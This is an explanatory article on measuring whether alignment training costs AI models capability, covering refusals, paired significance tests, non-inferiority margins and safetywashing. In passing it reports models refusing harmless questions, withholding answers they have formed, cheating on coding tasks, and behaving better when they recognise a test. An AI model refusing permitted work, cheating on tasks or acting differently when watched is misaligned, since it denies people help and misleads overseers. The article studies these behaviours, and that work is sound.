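To test whether shorter reasoning explains a drop in score, the developer can run both models with the same reasoning budget. The test script prompts a model for a final answer when it reaches the budget, and prompts it to continue if it starts to finish early. If the scores then match, the training changed how long the model reasons by default and left its ability intact. The budget has to be large, because a model can score lower with interrupted reasoning than with no reasoning. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67%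 of competition maths problems with no reasoning and 17% when its reasoning was cut to a tenth of the usual length.

### Suppressed or erased

A model that refuses a question may still have the answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this on 26 models with 864 questions from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as domestic violence and gay rights, and 47 as harmless, with the rest in between. They scored a model's accuracy by how close its answer came to a country's average answer, from 0 for an answer at the opposite end of the scale to 1 for an exact match.

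The fully trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Zahraei and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-3 32B, on the sensitive questions at each stage of training.

| Stage | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

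Refusals nearly quadrupled after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy did not fall. The rise over all of training is smaller because the pretrained model already failed to answer a fifth of the questions. The accuracies in the table are not directly comparable, because the model answered different questions at each stage. The team therefore repeated the comparison for the 7-billion-parameter version, using only questions it had answered at all four stages. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the pretrained model to 0.581 after preference training.

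The team also looked at the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer as it refused. These hidden answers were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers models gave freely to sensitive questions (0.718 against 0.690). The paper calls this the "alignment veto", meaning the model has formed an answer but its training blocks it. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the hidden answers were no closer on average, so their advantage applies only to a narrow range of topics.

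The refusal counts also needed correcting. An AI judge had labelled the refusals, but people checked 500 of them and found that 136 contained an answer. After correction, the excess of refusals on sensitive questions across all 26 models fell from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

A model can probably also retain scientific knowledge that it refuses to give. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that when two small models had to pick a letter, they were as accurate on biology and chemistry questions that they often refused in open form as on the rest. But a survey answer takes one step, while many GPQA questions take several, and the probabilities at the start of a refusal cannot show whether the model would have completed those steps. The veto result is a good reason to treat a refused science question as unknown instead of failed, but it is not evidence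 that safety training leaves reasoning intact.

A model can also temporarily lose access to knowledge without refusing to answer. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then appeared to forget it within the first 150 steps of training on another. The researchers briefly retrained it on half of the original data and tested it on the other half. It recovered almost completely when retrained after those 150 steps, and still reached 96% when retrained after all the training on the new task. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept them.

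*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results to two simultaneous processes. The model reversibly loses access to many old facts together, while individual facts erode slowly and permanently. In some of the paper's experiments, recall collapsed and then recovered while the model trained only on new facts. Someone who tests a single checkpoint could therefore mistake a temporary collapse for permanent damage.

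### A diagnostic procedure

When an aligned model scores lower than its baseline, the developer can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Sort the responses** of both models into right, wrong, refused, blocked by a filter, unreadable and cut off. Read everything outside the first two groups, and a sample of the wrong answers in case the grader misread them.
2. **Correct the set-up and run both models again** with the right templates, the same shuffled options and a higher token cap. If the gap closes, the test caused it.
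3. **Report accuracy over all questions and over answered ones**, and score the baseline on the questions the aligned model answered. Refusals cannot explain a gap that remains on those.
4. **Compare the length of the reasoning**, then give both models the same budget. A gap that closes came from thinking less.
5. **Allow several attempts per question.** A model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time, so count the questions it gets right in most of its attempts. If it now gets a question right only occasionally, it has become less reliable. If it does no better than guessing on questions the baseline always gets right, real loss is more likely.
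6. **Put a few worked examples in the prompt.** If they restore the score, the model had probably misunderstood what kind of answer the test required.
7. **Retrain both models briefly on other science questions**, such as those in the larger GPQA set that are not in Diamond. If the aligned model catches up with the retrained baseline, the knowledge was probably still there. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because practice can teach a skill again. A gap that survives this step as well is the best evidence that the training erased some ability.

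## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

A gap that remains after the checks in the previous section may still be due to chance. The Safety Tax study by Huang and colleagues, the source of several scores quoted so far, shows how to find out. It reported both large and small losses and contradicted another team's claim that the same kind of training does no harm.

### The Safety Tax experiment

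Huang and colleagues took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a DeepSeek model distilled from R1. All three started as the same Qwen model, but different groups had used different data to train them to reason.

The team fine-tuned copies of each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two kinds of answer. The direct refusals contained a single fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. The longer answers, which reason at length before declining, came from SafeChain, a dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) released. To measure safety, the team gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and had a moderation model judge the answers.

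| Model | Safety training | GPQA, of 198 | MATH-500, of 500 | AIME 2024, of 30 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 116 (58.6%) | 458 | 12 | 60.4% |
| s1.1 | Direct refusals | 70 (35.4%) | 244 | 4 | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 102 (51.5%) | 437 | 9 | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | None | 110 (55.6%) | – | – | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek | Direct refusals | 80 (40.4%) | – | – | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 108 (54.5%) | – | – | 42.1% |
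| LIMO | None | 98 (49.5%) | – | – | 29.5% |
| LIMO | Direct refusals | 69 (34.8%) | – | – | 1.2% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 82 (41.4%) | – | – | 30.5% |

*Right answers, calculated from the percentages in Huang and colleagues. MATH-500 and AIME are tests of competition mathematics, which the team reported only for s1.1.*

The paper doesn't specify which version of GPQA it used. It was almost certainly GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, because the reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198 and don't fit the 448 questions in the main set.

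Training on direct refusals made the models very safe, but they answered 29 to 46 fewer questions correctly. With SafeChain, the drop was 2 to 16 questions, but safety also improved much less. LIMO gave slightly more harmful answers after SafeChain training than before.

### Standard errors

The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a sample of all the similar questions that specialists could have written, and another 198 would have given the same model a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating every test this way, because a developer who says a model is still good at science is making a claim about science questions in general.

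The standard error measures how much a score varies from one such sample to another:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. s1.1 answered 116 of 198 questions correctly, so its standard error is the square root of 0.586 × 0.414 / 198, or 3.5 percentage points. The true score will usually lie within about two standard errors of the measured one, so s1.1's true score could plausibly be between 52% and 65%.

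A difference between two scores has a larger standard error than a single score, because both scores vary. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z. If training had no effect, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so a value outside that range counts as significant at the 5% level.

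| Model | Safety training | Right answers | Loss in points | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Direct refusals | 116 → 70 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | Direct refusals | 110 → 80 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| LIMO | Direct refusals | 98 → 69 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 116 → 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 110 → 108 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 98 → 82 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

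*Calculated from the counts above, treating the two scores in each row as independent.*

The losses from direct refusals stay significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for six comparisons. None of the losses from SafeChain is significant on GPQA Diamond, but s1.1 also dropped from 458 to 437 correct answers on MATH-500, which is significant by the same calculation (z = 2.2). The standard error is smaller on MATH-500 because it has more questions and because s1.1's scores on it are far from 50%, where scores vary most. A loss of 4.2 points there is therefore stronger evidence than a loss of 7.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

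These formulas rely on a bell-curve approximation that becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated results and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the approximation can fail completely. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true score were certain to be 100%. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian one.

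AIME has only 30 questions, so s1.1's results there need this caution. Its fall from 12 correct answers to 4 after training on direct refusals has a z of 2.4 (p = 0.014). Fisher's exact test, which does not use the bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.04. AIME scores also vary a lot when the same model takes the test again. *A Sober Look* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of up to 15 points on AIME 2024.

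### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues concluded that training on their dataset makes reasoning models safer and "preserves" their performance on six tests of mathematics and coding. Huang and colleagues later wrote that their own results contradict this.

Jiang and colleagues trained smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, more than half of which answer harmless requests. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues did not run GPQA, so the only tests both teams ran are MATH-500 and AIME.

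On MATH-500, the 7-billion model went from 417 right answers to 418 and the 8-billion model from 433 to 416. With 95% intervals, treating the scores as independent, the three estimates of SafeChain's effect are:

- s1.1 (32 billion): a loss of 4.2 points, give or take 3.8
- 8-billion model: a loss of 3.4 points, give or take 4.4
- 7-billion model: a gain of 0.2 points, give or take 4.6

Any true loss between about 1 and 4 points would fit all three, so the papers' conclusions conflict much more than their data do. Jiang and colleagues did not show that SafeChain preserves mathematical ability, and the evidence that it reduces that ability is fairly weak.

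The AIME results show how little we can conclude from 30 questions. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 12 correct answers to 10, while the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5 to 13. That rise is barely significant on its own (p = 0.047 by Fisher's test) and is the most striking of several results on a very noisy test, so it is poor evidence that safety training made the model better at mathematics.

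A significant difference can also have a cause other than ability. Training on SafeChain raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the coding test HumanEval from 39.0% to 63.4%, far too much to be chance. But training on a comparison dataset with short GPT-3.5 answers raised it to 62.2% and cut the model's score on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, from 39.3% to 14.5%. Both datasets probably fixed a problem with how the model presented its HumanEval answers.

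Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain hurt the DeepSeek model least and suggested this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. This may be right, but the GPQA scores don't establish it. The DeepSeek model lost 6.1 points less than s1.1, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 points.

### Comparing question by question

Both models answered the same 198 questions, but the calculations so far treat them as if they had taken different tests. A question that is hard for a model is usually hard for its fine-tuned copy too. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by comparing the two models' results on each question.

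Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no information about which model is better. Let L be the number of questions the model lost (right before training, wrong after) and G the number it gained (wrong before, right after). If training made no difference overall, each changed question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947, and it can be written as:

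z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

The numerator is the net loss, which is the difference between the two totals. The denominator depends on how many questions changed between right and wrong, and you can't work that out from the totals.

After SafeChain training, s1.1 had a net loss of 14 questions. If it lost 17 and gained 3, then 20 changed and z is 3.1, which is strong evidence of a loss. If it lost 47 and gained 33, then 80 changed and z is only 1.6. The loss is significant at the 5% level if about 51 or fewer questions changed. An exact test, which treats each changed question as a fair coin toss, is stricter and lowers the limit to 44. The paper does not report how many questions changed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the loss is significant.

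In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied compressed models, which use less memory than the originals and may be less accurate. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B each had a net loss of 13 questions on GPQA. One got 17 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly and 4 right that the original had missed. A net loss at least that large would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The other lost 195 and gained 182, and with that many changed answers, a net loss of 13 could easily happen by chance.

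The same team recommends a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for losses. This version detects losses more easily and suits a developer worried about an alignment tax. Under the exact one-sided test, s1.1's loss would be significant if no more than about 60 questions had changed. The developer has to choose this version before seeing the results, because switching to it afterwards roughly halves the p-value.

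*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) provides a way to guess the missing number. It compares the answers of many pairs of models and finds that the variance of the paired difference on a question is usually close to p(1 − p). For s1.1, this implies that about 49 questions changed, which puts the loss at the edge of significance. For LIMO, it implies that about 50 changed, which would make a net loss of 16 significant (p = 0.03 by the exact test). This is only a guess, because a model and its fine-tuned copy may be more alike than the pairs Wang studied, but it suggests that the unpaired test was too lenient on SafeChain.

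A large number of changed answers is not by itself a sign of damage. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama model on a different type of chip, 13 GPQA answers went from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, so the score stayed the same. The team had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. In theory this should have kept every answer the same, but tiny rounding differences were enough to change some of them.

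### Asking each question several times

At normal settings, a reasoning model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Some of the changes in a paired comparison would therefore appear even if training had done nothing. Running the test several times and averaging the results for each question reduces this variation between attempts.

Suppose that in a single pass over the test, a share of questions s changes because of random answering, and a further share d reflects lasting differences between the models. With K passes per model, the standard error of the paired difference is about:

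standard error = √( (d + s/K) / n )

More passes shrink s/K towards zero but don't affect d. To estimate the two shares, the developer can run the baseline twice and count how many answers change between right and wrong. If 10% change between the two baseline runs and 15% change between the baseline and the aligned model, then s is about 10% and d about 5%. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error is then 2.8 points with one pass and 1.7 points with ten. Passes beyond ten barely reduce it, because it can't fall below about 1.6 points.

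Averaging over repeated answers to each question often helps a lot. Wang found that random answering usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than lasting differences do. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, a typical pair of models needs to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

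The improvement is smaller in Miller's example with 198 questions. Going from one pass to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5, which are slightly too high because of an arithmetic error. The improvement is smaller because the example assumes models whose strengths differ a lot from question to question, which is probably not true of a model and its fine-tuned copy.

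Kübler and colleagues used repeated passes to detect a loss about as large as s1.1's. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B on GPQA and AIME 2025, asking each question 24 times, and then ran it again with less reasoning allowed. Its GPQA score fell from 65.8% to 59.5%. Across both tests, the loss was 7 points, with a p-value of about 0.00001, the smallest their procedure could return.

#### Repeats are not new questions

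Ten passes over 198 questions produce 1,980 answers, but using n = 1,980 in the formulas is a serious mistake. If a model always gives the same answers, and it loses 32 questions and gains 18, z is 2.0 for a single pass. Nine more identical passes would add no information, but the totals would become 320 losses and 180 gains, and z would rise to 6.3.

The right method is to average each question's results first and treat the 198 averages as the data. Since these averages are no longer just right or wrong, McNemar's test doesn't apply. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

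1. For each question, subtract the aligned model's average from the baseline's. The mean of these differences is the observed loss.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the two models' labels had been swapped on that question, and calculate the mean again.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these random means that are at least as large as the observed loss.

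Repeated questions can also enter a test unnoticed. Kübler and colleagues count 1,192 GPQA questions, which is the sum of the three GPQA sets (198, 448 and 546). The larger sets contain the smaller ones, so some questions are counted three times, and the p-value of 0.4% above overstates the evidence. Groups of related questions cause a similar problem. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT lost points, has many questions about each paragraph, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

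Averaging over repeats is a better way to get steadier scores than lowering the temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation that averaging would remove into lasting differences that remain after averaging.

Adding questions or passes does not account for variation between training runs, because every pass uses the same trained weights. If training runs varied as much as those of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the z values for direct refusals would drop from 4.8, 3.1 and 3.0 to about 3.5, 2.3 and 2.2. These losses would still be significant, and their appearance in three different models is further evidence that they are real. The SafeChain losses would not be significant with that much variation.

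### How small a loss a test can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a loss of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison with one pass per model, the smallest loss that reaches this is about:

smallest detectable loss = 2.8 × √( share of questions that change / n )

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at 5%, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

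| Questions that change | Smallest loss GPQA Diamond detects | Questions needed for a 2-point loss | Questions needed for a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points | 1,000 | 3,900 |
| 15% | 7.7 points | 2,900 | 11,800 |
| 25% | 10.0 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |

*Calculated for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection.*

If 15% of answers switch between right and wrong after training, one pass over GPQA Diamond reliably detects only a loss of about 8 points (15 questions) or more. An unpaired comparison would need a loss of about 14 points. Detecting a 2-point loss takes roughly 2,900 questions. The largest GPQA set has only 546, so a developer who cares about a loss that small has to add other tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions.

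Running a test that size is expensive for a reasoning model. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions on which the model's result is unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing those left a little more than half of the test, which still contained 86% of the questions on which one compressed model differed from the original.

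This shortcut is riskier for alignment training than for compression because it removes the easiest questions, which safety-trained models sometimes refuse. A model that had started to refuse a tenth of these questions could look undamaged on the shortened test. Keeping a random sample of them would guard against this.

### Why "no significant drop" does not show preservation

A test with too few questions can miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that alignment training left the model's abilities intact. The DeepSeek model got 110 questions right before SafeChain training and 108 after, but the 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 9. The result is compatible with no effect, and also with a loss large enough to worry most people.

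Treating a non-significant difference as no loss also favors weak tests, because anyone who wants to report "no significant loss" can nearly guarantee it by using only 30 questions. On AIME, which has 30, a model that drops from 12 right answers to 6 has lost half its score, yet z is only 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

A model's score on one test can stay exactly the same even when the model has become worse elsewhere. In one experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a Llama model stored its intermediate results less precisely. On GPQA, it missed 25 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 25 it had previously missed, so its score stayed at 28.61%. Across all 25,282 questions in the six tests, it lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042. That is a drop of only 0.8 points, but the chance of such a result without a real loss is about 1 in 60,000.

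*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims of "negligible" loss made by developers of compressed models. In none of the 16 cases had the developers stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible, or released question-by-question results for the tests they relied on. The sample is small and does not include alignment papers, but claims that alignment training did no harm follow the same logic and need the same evidence.

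### The non-inferiority test

To show that capability was preserved, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which assumes an unacceptable loss and looks for evidence against it, whereas an ordinary test assumes no loss. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

First, the developer fixes a margin, which is the largest loss that would still count as preserved. After the test, the developer calculates an interval for the change in score. The model passes if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin:

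change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

With 1.645, a model whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. A stricter developer can use 1.96, which lowers the chance to 2.5%.

Suppose the result changes on 15% of questions in one pass over GPQA Diamond, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. If the score is the same before and after training, the lower end of the interval is −4.5 points, so the model passes with a margin of 5 points but not 4. An unchanged score, which developers often cite as evidence that capabilities are preserved, therefore rules out only losses larger than about 4.5 points.

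A developer also can't count on a harmless method leaving the score unchanged. For such a method to have an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84), or about 7 points. The same chance of passing with a 2-point margin would take about 2,300 questions. If the method lowers the true score by 1 point, it would take four times as many, because the test has to distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss.

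Repeated passes can help here too. Twelve passes over GPQA Diamond are enough for a 2-point margin if all of the 15% comes from randomness in answering, but no number is enough if it all comes from lasting differences.

Singh calculated how many questions this takes for compressed models, using the share of answers that changed in published results. On GPQA, that share was typically 4.8%, so a 2-point margin needs 749 questions. Singh says these question counts give an 80% chance of passing a two-sided equivalence test, which also rules out a large gain. That chance is actually 60%, because a model has to pass on both sides, but 80% is correct for the one-sided test here. GPQA Diamond has too few questions for a single run to support a 2-point margin, even when two models are that similar.

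The results of Huang and colleagues can be judged this way using a margin of 5 points and the unpaired standard errors, the only ones available. For direct refusals, the interval for the change runs from −31 to −15 points for s1.1 and from −23 to −7 for each of the other two models. All three intervals lie entirely below −5, so the loss is larger than the margin. For SafeChain, the intervals run from −15 to +1, −9 to +7 and −16 to 0. These results don't establish whether SafeChain preserved the models' abilities or caused an unacceptable loss.

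A loss can also be real and acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a significant difference for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. The paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a 10-point margin would be far too wide for judging an alignment tax.

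A useful test must also be one that a model can fail. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance and compared models on 635 items. One set-up using GPT-5.3-chat counted as equivalent to GPT-5.2, but the best set-up using GPT-4.1 did not; it would have needed a margin of 12 points. The pass is more credible because another set-up failed with the same margin and number of items.

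### Setting the margin

No formula gives the right margin, but several considerations narrow the choice.

The equivalence margin has to be smaller than the smallest loss that would matter to users. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should reason and when they should use tools, tested for equivalence with a margin of 5 points, which was also the smallest effect it aimed to detect. A model could therefore pass and still show an effect of about that size, a limitation the paper states.

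**The gain from the previous training stage can help set the margin.** Reasoning training raised LIMO from 80 right answers to 98, and SafeChain training then lowered it to 82. A margin of 5 points, or about 10 questions, would have allowed LIMO to lose more than half of its gain. The same margin is less than a third of the 36 questions s1.1 had gained. A developer could reasonably set the margin at a quarter of the previous stage's gain, but for LIMO that is only about 2 points, which requires a larger test.

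**The margin should be smaller for a flagship model.** Such a model scores near the ceiling of GPQA Diamond, where the score doesn't show much of the capability it loses, so the same drop in score reflects a larger loss.

**Small losses add up.** If a developer tests each of five training stages against the previous one with a 2-point margin, the model can pass every time and end up nearly 10 points worse. Testing the final model against the original baseline, with one margin for the whole process, prevents this.

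The developer should write the margin down before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to choose one that the model happens to pass. If nobody set a margin in advance, the developer can still report the smallest margin that each result would have passed, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does under the name "exclusion bound". Readers can then see how large a loss the data rule out and decide whether a smaller one would matter.

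For most alignment methods, a margin of 2 points on a few large tests seems a sensible standard. GPQA Diamond can be a rougher check on difficult science, with enough passes to support a margin of about 5 points. A developer who can't run this much testing can still report the interval and say that the question is open.

### What to publish

A reader can check a claim that capability was preserved if the developer publishes the following:

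1. **The margin**, the reason for choosing it, and the date on which the developer fixed it.
2. **The size of the experiment**, meaning the number of questions in each test, passes per question and training runs per arm.
3. **The change in score with its interval**, calculated from paired results. Two separate scores with separate error bars are not enough.
4. **The number of questions lost and gained.** If Huang and colleagues had added these two numbers for each comparison, any reader could have run McNemar's test.
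5. **The result of the non-inferiority test**, or the exclusion bound if there was no margin.
6. **Question-by-question results for both models**, with a label that identifies each question. For GPQA, the labels and marks are enough, and leaving out the text keeps the questions from leaking into training data.

Most of this takes almost no extra work, because every test run already produces the data. But it is easy to forget to label each result with its question. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept the result of every question under each condition but did not record which results belonged to the same question, so it could not run a paired test on its 5,000 questions. Its claim of equivalence had to rely on the averages of three runs.

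## Telling targeted gains from general gains

Some alignment training seems to raise a model's science score. That is reassuring about the alignment tax, but it makes the alignment result harder to interpret. A model that gets better at chemistry will give fewer false answers about it, so it may score higher on a truthfulness test without being any more honest.

A targeted gain is an improvement in the aligned behaviour that a change in general ability does not explain. A general gain also appears on tasks the training did not aim at, such as science questions or coding. Users benefit from both, but a developer could get a general gain by training a larger model, without any alignment method. One training run can produce both kinds of gain, so the developer has to estimate the size of each.

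### Safety tests that track ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests follow general ability. Their title is a word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The method has four steps:

1. Run many models on a set of ability tests. The team used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K.
2. Rescale each test so that the models average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. This stops tests with widely spread scores from dominating.
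3. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, a technique called principal component analysis. That sum is a model's capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety test, then compare the two rankings. The Spearman correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

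| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally relevant in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by an AI model | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Right answers to hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
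| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

*Correlations for chat models in Ren and colleagues, rounded. A higher score always means safer.*

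For comparison, ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore no more distinct from ability than ability tests are from one another. About half of the safety tests the team examined correlated highly with ability.

GPQA is on the list because some researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Its correlation of 0.78 supports using it as a measure of general ability, at least for 2024 models.

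ETHICS measures a model's knowledge of what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure its behavior. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge are more likely to correlate with ability, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

A negative correlation means more capable models look less safe. This follows from how WMDP is scored. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

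The scoring formula can also make a test of behaviour measure ability instead. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and gets 60% right. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and lower is better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between models' Brier scores and their accuracy on MMLU, compared with 0.20 for a formula that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. An improved Brier score may therefore reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration.

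### What critics reply

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented these results in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader called shash42 objected that abler models are often newer, and that their developers may have done more safety work on them. The correlations would then reflect how companies have trained models so far and reveal little about the tests. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by choosing which models to include.

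The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models and ability tests chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked about slope, or how many points a safety score rises for a given rise in ability. Slope is more useful than correlation for judging a single training run. Suppose the weakest model scores 70 on a safety test, the strongest scores 72, and the rest fall in between in order of ability. The correlation is perfect, but a small gain in ability could not explain a nine-point rise on that test.

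Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much these correlations can change with the sample. They combined MMLU and GPQA Diamond into one ability score and compared it with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 after they added 19 more, but the samples are too small to establish that the relationship really weakened. The correlation between MMLU and one measure of judging risk fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

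A high correlation is therefore a reason to distrust a test, but it doesn't show that a particular method's gain on that test came from ability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a more direct check, giving one model different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same, the safety test probably measures more than ability.

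### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh and colleagues reported that both alignment and science scores rose. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each built around one trait and one of twelve subject areas. A conversation about planning might involve coming off a medication safely or installing a risky software update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and training rewarded answers that met them.

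These conversations made up 5% of the aligned model's reinforcement learning data, and the compute-matched control had none. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the control scored 40.6% and the aligned model 60.7%.

That result is close to the training, so the team also ran 53 alignment tests that it or others had built independently. They cover deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice. The aligned model did better on 44 of them, and the average change was a gain of 9.1 points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant. However, all 53 results come from the same two training runs, so one lucky run could raise many of the scores together.

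Sixteen of the tests use data from real use of OpenAI's products, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises an artificial test. The aligned model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. Its average gain on the other 37 tests must have been about 11.5 points. The real conversations may leave less room for improvement, but 3.6 points is probably closer to the improvement users would notice.

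Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how far the training generalises by training another model only on beneficial conversations about health. It beat the control on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly. On a coding test for whether a model avoids cheating, it scored 40.0%, compared with 13.6% for the control. Another model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests. The gains therefore extend well beyond the subjects in the training data.

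### The rise on GPQA Diamond

The team also ran four capability tests at the end of training. HMMT uses problems from a university-run mathematics competition, and SWE-Bench Pro tests realistic software engineering.

| Test | Control | Aligned model | Change | 95% interval | Rules out a 3-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 | Yes |
| HMMT | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 | Yes |
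| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 | Yes |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 | No |

*Scores in percent from Jagadeesh and colleagues. The last column applies a 3-point non-inferiority margin to the lower end of each interval.*

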